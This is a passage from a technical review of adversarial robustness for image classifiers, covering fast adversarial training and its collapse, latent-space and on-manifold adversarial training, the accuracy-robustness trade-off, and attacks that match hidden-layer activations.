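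Later work on the collapse fits this. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the loss surfaces of individual layers before, during and after a collapse and found that the early layers distort first. Kumari and colleagues got their best results from deeper layers, but they started from PGD-trained networks that had not collapsed, so their hidden-layer attack served a different purpose.

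### Skipping the pixel attack

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces*, removed the pixel attack altogether. They perturb the logits, the class scores just before the final conversion to probabilities. If z_y is the highest score and z_s the second highest, the smallest shift that makes the two equal is

Δ_y = −(z_y − z_s)/2 and Δ_s = +(z_y − z_s)/2

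with every other score unchanged. This takes no gradient to compute. Scores of (5, 3, 0) become (4, 4, 0), which raises the loss for the first class from about 0.13 to 0.70.

The method shifts only images whose top two scores are close, because a small pixel change could not flip the predictions for the rest. To choose the cutoff, Qian and colleagues ran FGSM on a separately trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the average gap between the top two scores was 3.63 for images whose predictions FGSM could flip and 11.85 for the others, so they set the cutoff at 3.63.

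| Training time | Logit shift | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 4 epochs | 2.86 min | 7.63 min | 7.73 min | 17.37 min |
| 100 ImageNet classes, AlexNet, 15 epochs | 4.25 h | 12.54 h | 15.59 h | 53.45 h |

The time saved is large, but the evidence of robustness is weak. Qian and colleagues tested their classifiers only on images made to fool a different, ordinarily trained network, which is an easier test than attacking the classifiers directly. Even so, their CIFAR-10 classifier scored 2 to 15 points below the three adversarially trained ones. Their ImageNet classifier scored 7 to 10 points above them, but its clean accuracy was also 8 to 11 points higher. The PGD-trained network did worse on ImageNet than an ordinary one, so the test there probably reflects clean accuracy more than resistance to attack.

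The method's design is another reason to doubt it. Only a fixed formula with no weights follows the logits, so there is no sub-network above them to harden. Shifting the logits in effect changes the loss, so that the network trains more on examples it classifies by a narrow margin, and it can widen the gap between its scores by scaling them all up. Qian and colleagues also prove that a small pixel change corresponds to a limited change in the latent space, but the method would need the reverse guarantee, that some permitted pixel change produces the shifted logits.

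### How fast methods prevent the collapse now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained them all the same way, using a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets for 100 epochs with no extra data. The CIFAR-10 figures below include two later results from other researchers who used the same setup.

| Method | How it prevents the collapse | AutoAttack | Training time |
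|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No remedy | 37.28% | 0.55 h |
| l^p-FGSM | Changes the norm that shapes the attack step | 46.77% | 0.57 h |
| Gradient alignment | Penalises misaligned pixel gradients | 47.99% | 1.56 h |
| LIET | Removes label information during training | 49.99% | 0.72 h |
| Pan's reset | Returns the weights to their running average | 50.45% | 1.05 h |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 50.49% | 1.95 h |

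Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, usually one saved before the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which introduced l^p-FGSM, reports that the strongest one-step methods all start the attack from a point other than the clean image and penalise differences between the class scores at that point and at the attacked image.

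Pan's method instead penalises differences between the class scores of the clean image and those of the attacked one. In Pan's tests, measuring these differences from the attack's starting point rather than from the clean image destroyed the network's robustness. As a safeguard, if PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the weights to their running average, which changes too slowly to follow the collapse. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none of four did with it. The timing of the reset is delicate. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the run finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because there the running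 average drifts along with the weights.

Teymourian and colleagues' SORA adjusts the length of the pixel step instead. Like SLAT, it uses a gradient that training provides with almost no extra computation, here the pixel gradient at the attacked image. SORA compares this with the gradient at the start of the step to measure how much the slope has changed. If the slope has fallen to a fraction v of its original value over a step of length α₀, a quadratic loss would peak at a distance of α₀/(1 − v) from the start, and SORA uses that distance to set the maximum step for the next batch. In one FGSM run, the agreement between the two gradients began to drop about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly diverged from FGSM accuracy.

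All of these methods act on pixels, class scores or weights. Research on the collapse also looks at hidden activations, but it measures or constrains them instead of perturbing them. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) links the collapse to large differences between a network's activations on clean and attacked images, and describes penalties on those differences that can prevent or cause the collapse. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), the basis for a chapter of Lin's thesis, presents a remedy that works layer by layer but perturbs the weights instead of the activations.

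Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include SLAT, and none of its categories covers hidden-layer perturbations. In an indirect comparison, SLAT does worse than LIET. It scored 4.0 points below PGD training on CIFAR-10, while LIET scored 0.5 below. But SLAT was trained without weight averaging, which raised PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49% in the benchmark.

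## What changes when the perturbed image must stay realistic?

Perturbing a hidden layer can produce activations that no image would produce, and perturbing pixels usually makes an image unrealistic. On-manifold adversarial training instead perturbs the low-dimensional code that a generative model turns into an image, so the classifier always receives a complete, plausible image. When the generative model is good, this tends to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary images. It gives them almost no protection against pixel attacks unless the training includes those too.

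### Realistic images as a thin surface

A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. Images of handwritten digits make up a tiny fraction of the possibilities. One can usually be turned into another by gradual changes, such as tilting the digit or thickening the stroke, that keep the image a digit throughout. This suggests that realistic images lie on or near a surface, called the manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each.

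A generative model's decoder describes this surface by mapping each code z to an image dec(z). If one entry of z controls a digit's tilt, a small change to that entry could rotate the digit by five degrees and turn some pixels along the edges of its strokes from black to white. A person would barely notice the rotation, but a pixel attack with a budget of 0.3 could not produce it. Conversely, the pixel attack can add faint speckle to the background, which no change to z would produce if the decoder is good.

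On-manifold adversarial training puts the search over codes inside the training loop:

min_θ E max_ζ L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with z = enc(x) and ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Each step of the inner search backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and then the decoder to find the change to the latent code that raises the loss most.

(A similar name covers a different method. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, train on "latent manifold adversarial examples", which are images with altered pixels, chosen to push the distribution of last-layer features away from that of clean images.)

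### Do pixel attacks leave the surface?

Measuring how far an attacked image is from the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, using a procedure they controlled. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees. The letter, the font and six transformation numbers fully determine an image, and the drawing procedure is differentiable, so it serves as a perfect decoder. The dataset has 960,000 training images and 40,000 test images.

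For each successful pixel attack on FONTS, they searched for the closest image that the recipe could draw with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original test image. The attacked image's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They had no recipe for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, so they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

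Almost any direction would be nearly perpendicular to the surface of realistic images. If the surface has six dimensions and the space has 784, a random direction has only about 9% of its length along the surface (√(6/784) ≈ 0.09). The near-right angle found for pixel attacks shows that they do not mainly exploit realistic variation, but not that they favour unrealistic variation more than chance would.

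Adversarial images also exist on the manifold, although Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar asymmetry on CIFAR-10, using PGD with every step projected either onto an approximate local manifold or off it. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the original image than the on-manifold ones, and only slightly farther from it than unconstrained examples. The on-manifold changes were visually meaningful. For example, a plane took on features of a bird.

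Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion using a cruder approximation of the image manifold. They computed the directions in which each class of CIFAR-10 images varies most and least, and allowed the attack to use only one group. An attack confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 12%, while the same kind of attack confined to the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because 500 directions is far more than the estimated 35 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and moving an image in a straight line along a direction of high variation need not give a realistic image.

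### Robustness on the manifold as accuracy

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could appear in the test set. Stutz and colleagues argue that misclassifying one is therefore an ordinary generalisation error, so robustness to such images and accuracy on new data should improve together.

Stutz and colleagues tested this by training small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size, and then attacking the codes of 2,500 test images. In their plots, both the test error and the attack's success rate fell as the training set grew. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They think their generated clothing images were not close enough to the errors a classifier really makes.

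A larger training set could improve both quantities for separate reasons, so the better test is whether training on the harmful images raises accuracy. On FONTS it raised accuracy substantially, especially with few training images. Most of the benefit remained when a learned decoder replaced the true one. The learned decoders came from VAE-GANs, trained one per class with a code of ten numbers. A VAE-GAN combines an encoder and decoder with a second network that judges whether the decoder's images look real. The gain was significant on EMNIST but small on Fashion-MNIST and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where many of the generated faces did not look realistic.

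Stutz and colleagues also tried adversarial transformation training, which needs no learned generator. It searches over six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate the real image. On FONTS, this is the same as searching the true manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the accuracy gain that the learned decoders had partly lost, and it did better than applying the same transformations at random.

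### What it does against pixel attacks

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues built a dataset, OM-ImageNet, whose images all lie exactly on the generator's surface, to avoid the question of how well the generator reproduces real photographs. They trained StyleGAN, a network that generates photograph-like images, on 69,480 photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they found the code w whose generated image g(w) matched it best and replaced the photograph with that image.

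Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), adds two worst-case losses for each image. One comes from an attack on the pixels, with δ limited to 4/255, and the other from an attack on the code, with λ limited to 0.02:

max_δ L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max_λ L(f(g(w + λ)), y)

They trained ResNet-50 classifiers for at most 20 epochs and tested them with 50-step PGD on the pixels and on the code. The last two columns show the same networks' results on the original photographs.

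| Training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Code PGD | Clean, real photographs | Pixel PGD, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 67.21% | 0.00% |
| Attack on pixels | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 71.08% | 37.32% |
| One-step attack on code | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 79.15% | 0.19% |
| Five-step attack on code | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 73.88% | 0.35% |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 74.72% | 34.63% |

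Training against code attacks raised clean accuracy by 3.4 to 6.1 points but did not protect the networks against pixel attacks. Training against pixel attacks barely improved robustness to code attacks. DMAT's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of pixel training, and its accuracy under pixel PGD was only 1.0 point lower. The gap was 2.1 points when an image counted as misclassified if any of three pixel attacks fooled the network. Training against the weaker, one-step code attack gave the highest clean accuracy, which matches Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger hidden-layer perturbations help accuracy less.

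On real photographs, DMAT scored 74.72%, 7.5 points above the ordinary network's 67.21%. However, every network in the table, including the ordinary one, was trained on generated copies. The comparison therefore lacks a network trained on the photographs themselves, which is what most people would use. DMAT's loss of robustness to pixel PGD was also larger on real photographs, at 2.7 points.

DMAT's advantage over pixel training was clearest on attacks not used in any of the training. Accuracy was 31.78% for DMAT and 19.76% for pixel training under an attack that adds fog, 51.36% and 41.98% under an attack limited by Euclidean distance, and 51.19% and 46.39% under simulated snow. When Lin and colleagues built DMAT on TRADES instead of PGD training, adding the code attack raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17% but lowered accuracy under pixel PGD by a similar amount, from 46.06% to 42.57%.

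Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why neither kind of training covers for the other. They analyse a classifier that models the data as Gaussian, with a variance λ for each direction, and that relies less on directions it believes to be highly variable. In a slightly modified form of the min-max problem, they can solve for the variances that the classifier ends up with. Training against pixel attacks multiplies each variance by

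½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(¼ + 1/(Lλ))

where L gets smaller as the budget grows. With L = 1, a direction of variance 10 has its variance multiplied by about 1.2, and a direction of variance 0.1 by about 13.7. The classifier learns to distrust the directions in which real images hardly vary, which are the ones leading off the manifold. Training against code attacks multiplies every variance on the manifold by the same factor, ½ + 1/L + √(¼ + 1/L), and does not inflate the others at all. The off-manifold directions that a pixel attack uses remain as dangerous as before.

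Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked real networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacked images for code-trained networks had more variance in the main directions of the data, while those for pixel-trained networks had more in the minor directions.

### Searching for pairs of generated images

In DMAT, the generator improves accuracy and the pixel attack provides robustness to pixel perturbations. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) aimed to make a generator help with pixel robustness as well.

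Jalal and colleagues began by attacking Defense-GAN, an earlier defence that replaces each incoming image with the nearest image a generator can draw, which is meant to remove any perturbation, and then classifies the replacement. Its designers had claimed 96% accuracy on attacked MNIST images, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already reduced this to 55%. Jalal and colleagues searched the generator's codes for an image close to the test image that the classifier got wrong. The generator can already draw such an image, so the replacement step returns nearly the same image and the classifier still gets it wrong. They averaged over random noise during the search because the replacement step does not recover exactly the same code. The attack reduced accuracy to 3%.

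To train a classifier, they gave the attacker more freedom. Instead of starting from a training image, the attack searches for any two codes z and z′ whose images are close together but that the classifier treats differently:

max over z, z′ of L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + 2ε

Here G is the generator, ε is the pixel budget, and η is the largest distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. A real image x is within η of some generated image. An attacked image x′ is within ε of x, so it is within η + ε of some generated image. Adding the distances along the path through x and x′ shows that these two generated images are at most η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε apart. The search covers only the few dimensions of the code, and it can find weak points far from any training image.

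Jalal and colleagues conclude that a classifier with no bad pairs on the generator's surface has no adversarial examples near real images. This holds for a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image, as Defense-GAN does. The argument does not rule out adversarial examples for a classifier that takes x′ directly as input, because x′ and its nearest generated image can be η + ε apart and the classifier may label them differently.

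The MNIST experiment started from a network trained with PGD under a Euclidean budget of 1.5. Training then repeated a cycle about ten times: finding 50 bad pairs, taking one small gradient step to make the classifier agree on each pair, and running five more epochs of PGD training. The tests used ordinary pixel attacks on the MNIST test set.

| Attack on MNIST | PGD training | TRADES | PGD training with generated pairs |
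|---|---|---|---|
| 40-step PGD, budget 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 40-step PGD, budget 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| 100-step PGD, budget 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

This is the only result among these methods in which a generator seems to add a lot of robustness to pixel attacks, and there are reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. When the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the two ordinary defences lose 14 and 22 points, while the new network, which also trained at 1.5, loses one point. That stability would have had to come from about ten gradient steps on some 500 pairs in total. PGD is the only attack in the comparison, and a network whose gradients keep PGD from finding effective perturbations would give the same figures.

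Using generated pairs more often could make the classifier fit the generator's artefacts so closely that it guessed at random on real images. Jalal and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CelebA in a similar way, and the share of generated pairs that received two different labels fell from 57% to 22%. That test used only generated faces, so it does not show whether the classifier resists altered photographs.

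### Moving features across a decision boundary

In LADDER, Zhou uses the classifier's own activations as the code, rather than the output of a separate encoder, and trains a generator to turn them back into images. This combines hidden-layer perturbation with on-manifold training.

The procedure takes the activations z that enter the classifier's last layer and fits a linear support vector machine to them, a method that finds the flat boundary separating two classes with the widest margin. The direction d at right angles to this boundary is the shortest way across it. A learned weight β for each activation sets how much that activation moves, and the generator decodes the result:

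x̂ = G(z + εβd)

The classifier then trains on an equal mix of original images and decoded ones.

The decoded images keep the label of the image they came from, which is risky because the perturbation can change the class. Zhou shows a 2 turning into a 3 as ε grows, passing through images that people would struggle to label. Zhou regards these ambiguous images as useful for training near the boundary. LADDER has no safeguard against label changes like the separate generator that Stutz and colleagues use for each class.

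Zhou tested LADDER mostly on attacked images made without access to the defended network, arguing that many users of shared models face such attackers. On SVHN and CelebA, LADDER had the best average rank across clean accuracy and the various attacks. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 85.92%, below the ordinary network's 88.99%, and it scored 47.75% on transferred AutoAttack images, compared with 69.37% for a PGD-trained network. Zhou acknowledges that generator-based defences have difficulty with datasets like CIFAR-10.

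LADDER mostly failed when the attacker could use the network's gradients. On MNIST, it scored 9.02% under PGD, against 0.69% for an ordinary network and 76.28% for one trained on FGSM images. The comparison of clean accuracy is also weak, because Zhou's PGD-trained MNIST network reached only 90.79%, while Xiao and colleagues' PGD-trained network of the same LeNet type reached 98.73%. Zhou made 4,500 adversarial images for MNIST and retrained on those, which is a much weaker method than computing a new attack at every step. LADDER therefore improves on a worse trade-off than adversarial training normally involves.

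### When the generator draws the wrong images

If the learned surface differs from the true one, on-manifold training teaches the classifier about images that do not occur, and its accuracy on real images can fall. Stutz and colleagues saw the benefit shrink as their datasets became harder to model. Xiao and colleagues saw it turn into a loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against pixel attacks, against code attacks through a class-specific generator, or against both:

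| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Pixel PGD | Code PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Attack on pixels | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Attack on code | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against code attacks lowered clean accuracy by 12.9 points, more than pixel training did, and the network was no more robust to pixel attacks than before. Adding the code attack to pixel training gave no gain in clean accuracy, in contrast to DMAT's 4.7 points. On MNIST, where a generator has an easier job, training against code attacks changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. (Xiao and colleagues also report ImageNet figures, but all but one of the cells match Lin and colleagues' table, so they are not a second test.)

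The test images probably explain the difference from Lin and colleagues' result. Their main test set consists of generated images, which by construction match what the generator can produce. The CIFAR-10 test images are real, but the code attack's training images are only as good as the generator. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not include a network trained on the generator's unaltered copies of the images, so it cannot separate how much of the 12.9 points came from poor copies and how much from the attack.

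Two other groups found that the effect on clean accuracy depends on the quality of the images. In 2018, Song and colleagues proposed searching a generator's codes for images that fool a classifier, without tying them to any particular photograph. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on such images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. Training on images from their own generator raised clean accuracy. When they plotted the features of both sets with those of real faces, their own images mixed with the real ones, while Song and colleagues' images formed a more separate group. In Zhou's experiments, training on Song and colleagues' images did little harm on SVHN or CelebA but cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.99% to 48.66%.

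One response is to depend less on a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues' transformation training uses changes known to be harmless. *Manifold attack* (2020) describes a search that can cover weighted blends of reference points, and reports gaining about 13 points of robustness for a loss of about 1 point in accuracy in the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the generative model but has it learn a kind of natural variation already present in the data, and contrasts this with work that generates images to fool a network.

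### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Pixel training usually lowers clean accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it did so by 11 points. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, and proved for a synthetic dataset that no classifier can achieve both.

A conflict of this sort is easy to construct. Suppose a single measurement separates two classes, with a value of +0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. A classifier that uses it is always right without an attack. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.2 can make it always wrong, by making every A look like a B and every B look like an A. A classifier that ignores the measurement is unaffected by the attack but is right only half the time.

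Stutz and colleagues object that such an attacker has changed the true label. An example moved from +0.1 to −0.1 is now a B, so calling it a B is correct, and by their definition it is not an adversarial example. They make this objection to Tsipras and colleagues' dataset and conclude that the proof does not establish a conflict for real images, where a change of 8/255 does not turn a cat into a dog.

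Their evidence comes from varying the amount of training data while keeping the network and training method fixed. Without adversarial training, test error fell as the training set grew, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, so better accuracy did not make the networks less robust. The steady success rate may partly reflect a ceiling effect. The pixel budget was 0.3, and Xiao and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network kept only 3.92% accuracy at that budget. If nearly every attack already succeeds with few training images, the success rate has little room to rise as more are added.

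On FONTS, a network adversarially trained on pixel perturbations needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of an ordinary one. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the attack leaving the manifold, which means the network has to learn about noise patterns as well as letters. If they are right, enough data can make up for the accuracy lost to robust training, but with a fixed amount of data there is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When they combined pixel training with on-manifold training, accuracy rose but robustness to pixel attacks fell.

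Earlier work had proved that for some simple data distributions, no classifier achieves both the lowest ordinary error rate and the lowest error rate under attack. Javanmard and Mehrabi studied how this conflict changes when the data have a low-dimensional structure. They define the boundary risk as the error rate under attack minus the ordinary error rate, which is the share of images that a classifier gets right until someone perturbs them.

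In their main model, an image comes from a short code z with k entries, drawn from a normal distribution centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A matrix W turns the code into d pixel values, x = Wz, possibly followed by an increasing function applied to each pixel. The most accurate classifier recovers the code from the image and classifies that. Recovering the code removes any part of a perturbation that points off the manifold. The rest moves the code by at most ε/σ, where ε is the Euclidean budget and σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches a code.

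Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary risk of this classifier goes to zero as d grows, provided that

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ → 0

where p identifies the norm (2 for Euclidean distance, infinity for the max norm). In their example, every pixel has a variance of 1 and σ = √(d/k). With MNIST's 784 pixels and 14 estimated dimensions, σ would be about 7.5, and a Euclidean perturbation of length 1.5 would move the code by at most 0.2, compared with a natural spread of 1 in each entry. The classifier that is best on clean data is then nearly the best under attack.

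The structure makes such a classifier possible but does not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi give a counterexample that uses a single pixel and whose boundary risk stays above a fixed amount however large d becomes. They also prove that, even without knowledge of the manifold, ordinary Euclidean-norm adversarial training on data of this kind gives a linear classifier whose boundary risk goes to zero. Experiments with simulated data, and with digits from a simple statistical model fitted to MNIST, agreed with the theory.

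The max norm, which most of the image experiments use, is a harder case. Putting p = ∞ and σ = √(d/k) into the condition gives ε√k, which does not depend on the number of pixels. A low-dimensional manifold still helps, because k is small, but adding pixels no longer does. With k = 35, as estimated for CIFAR-10, and a budget of a tenth of a pixel's standard deviation, ε√k is about 0.6, which is not close to zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this does not prove that the conflict returns, but the theorem does not rule it out for the type of attack on which the loss of accuracy is best documented.

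## When does robustness in hidden layers protect against attacks on the image?

Robustness in a hidden layer protects against attacks on the image only if it covers every change in that layer's activations that a permitted change to the pixels can cause. Feature-space training rarely guarantees this, because it defends a norm ball around the clean activations, while the activations an attacker can reach depend on the earlier layers.

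### Reachable and defended changes

For an image x and a pixel budget ε, the reachable set contains every change that a permitted pixel perturbation μ can cause at the chosen layer:

R(x) = { h(x + μ) − h(x) : ‖μ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Feature-space training instead allows any change δ within some distance of zero, a region called a ball. Under the max norm, the ball is a box with equal sides. If the ball contains R(x) and the sub-network g answers correctly for every change in it, no permitted pixel change can fool the whole network on that image. If part of R(x) lies outside the ball, an attacker may be able to fool the network with a change from that part.

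Suppose an image has two pixels, measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. The early layers h multiply the first pixel by 4 and the second by 0.5. The sub-network g adds the two activations to get a score, and the network predicts class A when the score is positive. The pixel budget is 0.1, so an attacker can move the first activation by at most 0.4 and the second by at most 0.05.

| Attack | Change to activation 1 | Change to activation 2 | Worst drop in score | Image with score 0.3 | Image with score 0.6 |
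|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, budget 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Flips | Safe |
| Hidden layer, radius 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Safe | Safe |
| Hidden layer, radius 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Flips | Flips |

No hidden perturbation of radius 0.1 flips the image with a score of 0.3, but a pixel attack does. Radius 0.4 is the smallest that covers every pixel attack, but a hidden perturbation of that size can also flip the image with a score of 0.6, which no permitted pixel change can flip. Training at that radius would therefore guard this image against an attack that cannot happen through the pixels.

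Giving each activation its own limit, 0.4 for the first and 0.05 for the second, would solve the problem here but not in general, because activations usually share pixels. If both activations responded to the same pixel, one multiplying it by 4 and the other by −4, any pixel change would raise one activation as much as it lowered the other, and the score would not change. Separate limits of 0.4 would still allow both activations to fall together, lowering the score by 0.8.

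Sharing on this scale is normal in an image classifier. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, while a layer with 160 feature maps of 32 × 32 has 163,840 activations. The reachable set therefore has at most 3,072 dimensions in a space with more than fifty times as many, and small pixel changes cannot reach nearly all of the directions in the ball.

### Multiplying the sensitivity of two halves

The covering argument has a well-known algebraic form. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L_f, L_g and L_h are the constants of the whole network, the later layers and the early layers, then

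‖g(h(x + μ)) − g(h(x))‖ ≤ L_g ‖h(x + μ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L_g L_h ‖μ‖

so L_f ≤ L_g L_h. Kumari and colleagues use this bound to argue that making the sub-networks more robust can make the whole network more robust.

In the example, measuring changes in the max norm, L_h is 4 because the first pixel's multiplier is 4, and L_g is 2 because the score adds two activations. Their product is 8, so a budget of 0.1 allows a drop of 0.8, the same as for the hidden ball of radius 0.4. The network's actual constant is 4.5. The bound is loose because it combines the worst case for h with the worst case for g, but here the pixel attack can move only one activation by the full 0.4.

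The bound depends on the product of L_g and L_h, so halving one doesn't tighten it if the other doubles. This happens when training enlarges the activations, which makes a fixed hidden perturbation budget relatively smaller.

Conversely, a robust network can have fragile sub-networks, as Kumari and colleagues point out. If the early layers h divide their input by 100 and the later layers g multiply by 100, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but g alone has a constant of 100. The early layers shrink any pixel perturbation before it reaches g. Kumari and colleagues found that sub-networks of pixel-trained classifiers were easier to fool than the complete classifiers, but those classifiers could still be as robust as they seemed.

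Their estimates of the constants support the same conclusion. Compared with ordinary training, pixel training lowered the estimate for the whole network but did not consistently lower the estimates for the sub-networks. However, they estimated each constant by adding random noise to test images, which seldom finds the direction in which a network is most sensitive. The estimates for the sub-networks also depend on how large the activations are.

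### What the early layers are free to do

During feature-space training, the early layers h process only clean images, so the loss doesn't measure how far their activations would move if the pixels changed. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making h more sensitive to pixel changes.

An image with pixels 0.05 and 0.2 has activations 0.2 and 0.1 and a score of 0.3. Suppose training raises the first multiplier from 4 to 8.

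| First multiplier | Clean score | Worst score, hidden attack of radius 0.1 | Worst score, pixel attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.35 |

The clean score and the worst score under the hidden attack both improve, so the training loss falls. But the pixel attack does more damage than before, because it can now move the first activation by 0.8. This change alters the function the network computes, which a simple rescaling of the activations would not do.

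A loss on altered images would reflect the damage, which is a good reason to keep one, as Kumari and colleagues do in their fine-tuning method and Park and Lee do in their one-step method. Feature-space training alone can still give some protection, because the layers below the perturbed one need not learn to amplify changes to the image. Perturbing an early layer also leaves fewer layers free to amplify these changes, since every layer above it must cope with the perturbation. That may be part of the reason layerwise training, which perturbs every block, scored fairly well under FGSM on the pixels.

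### Giving one image the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) found in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that small pixel changes can move a hidden layer's activations in ordinarily trained classifiers almost to those of an unrelated photograph.

They start with two images, a source and a guide, and search for an image I that looks like the source but has the guide's activations at layer k:

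minimise ‖h_k(I) − h_k(I_guide)‖₂², with ‖I − I_source‖∞ < δ

The search never uses a class label. A limit of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale was usually enough, and the changes were barely visible. (δ here limits the pixels.)

In one test, Sabour and colleagues randomly paired 100 source images with 100 guide images from ImageNet and targeted FC7, a layer near the output of CaffeNet, an early deep classifier. CaffeNet never gave an altered image its source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. The other networks they tried gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

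The search moved the activations a long way. With a limit of 5, it closed at least a fifth of the distance between the source's and guide's activations in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs. With a limit of 10, 92% of the altered images ended up farther from their source than two images of the source's class typically are from each other. For 71 of 100 pairs in CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors by activation.

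Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered activations looked unnatural. They fitted a local statistical model to 15 real images near each guide, and it accounted for the altered image about as well as for other real images nearby. A defence that looks for strange activations at that layer would therefore have little to detect.

This result limits what hardening the later layers can do. If a permitted pixel change gives a photograph of a dog nearly the same activations as a photograph of a bus, a ball large enough to cover that change also contains activations that belong to buses. Training would then require g to output both "dog" and "bus" for nearly the same activations, which no choice of weights in g can achieve. The protection therefore has to come from early layers that let pixel changes move the activations less.

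The effect grew with depth. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations, reconstructions from lower layers still resembled the source image, while those from higher layers resembled the guide image. Targeting a lower layer required a larger pixel limit, and even then the reconstruction mixed the two images. Each layer seems to amplify small differences from the layer below. These were ordinary classifiers from the early 2010s, though, and the experiments do not show how far adversarial training on pixels shrinks the set of activations an attacker can reach.

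*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a closely related attack in which the target can be any list of activations, whether or not an image produces it. The attack follows the gradient of the distance to the target, in one step or several.

### Attacking the answer through a hidden layer

Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack also matches activations, but it computes its own target, alternating between updating that target and searching for pixels that produce it.

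The two-multiplier example shows why one round may not be enough. For the image with a score of 0.3, a hidden attack of radius 0.2 aims to lower both activations by 0.2, which would bring the score to −0.1. Moving the first pixel by 0.05 lowers its activation by the full 0.2. The second pixel would have to move by 0.4, but it can move by only 0.1, which lowers its activation by 0.05. The score is now 0.05, so the attack has failed, although a direct attack on the pixels would have succeeded. A second round, starting from the new activations, aims to lower the first one by another 0.2, which moves that pixel to its limit and flips the answer.

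Kumari and colleagues compared the attack with PGD on pixel-trained classifiers. A lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

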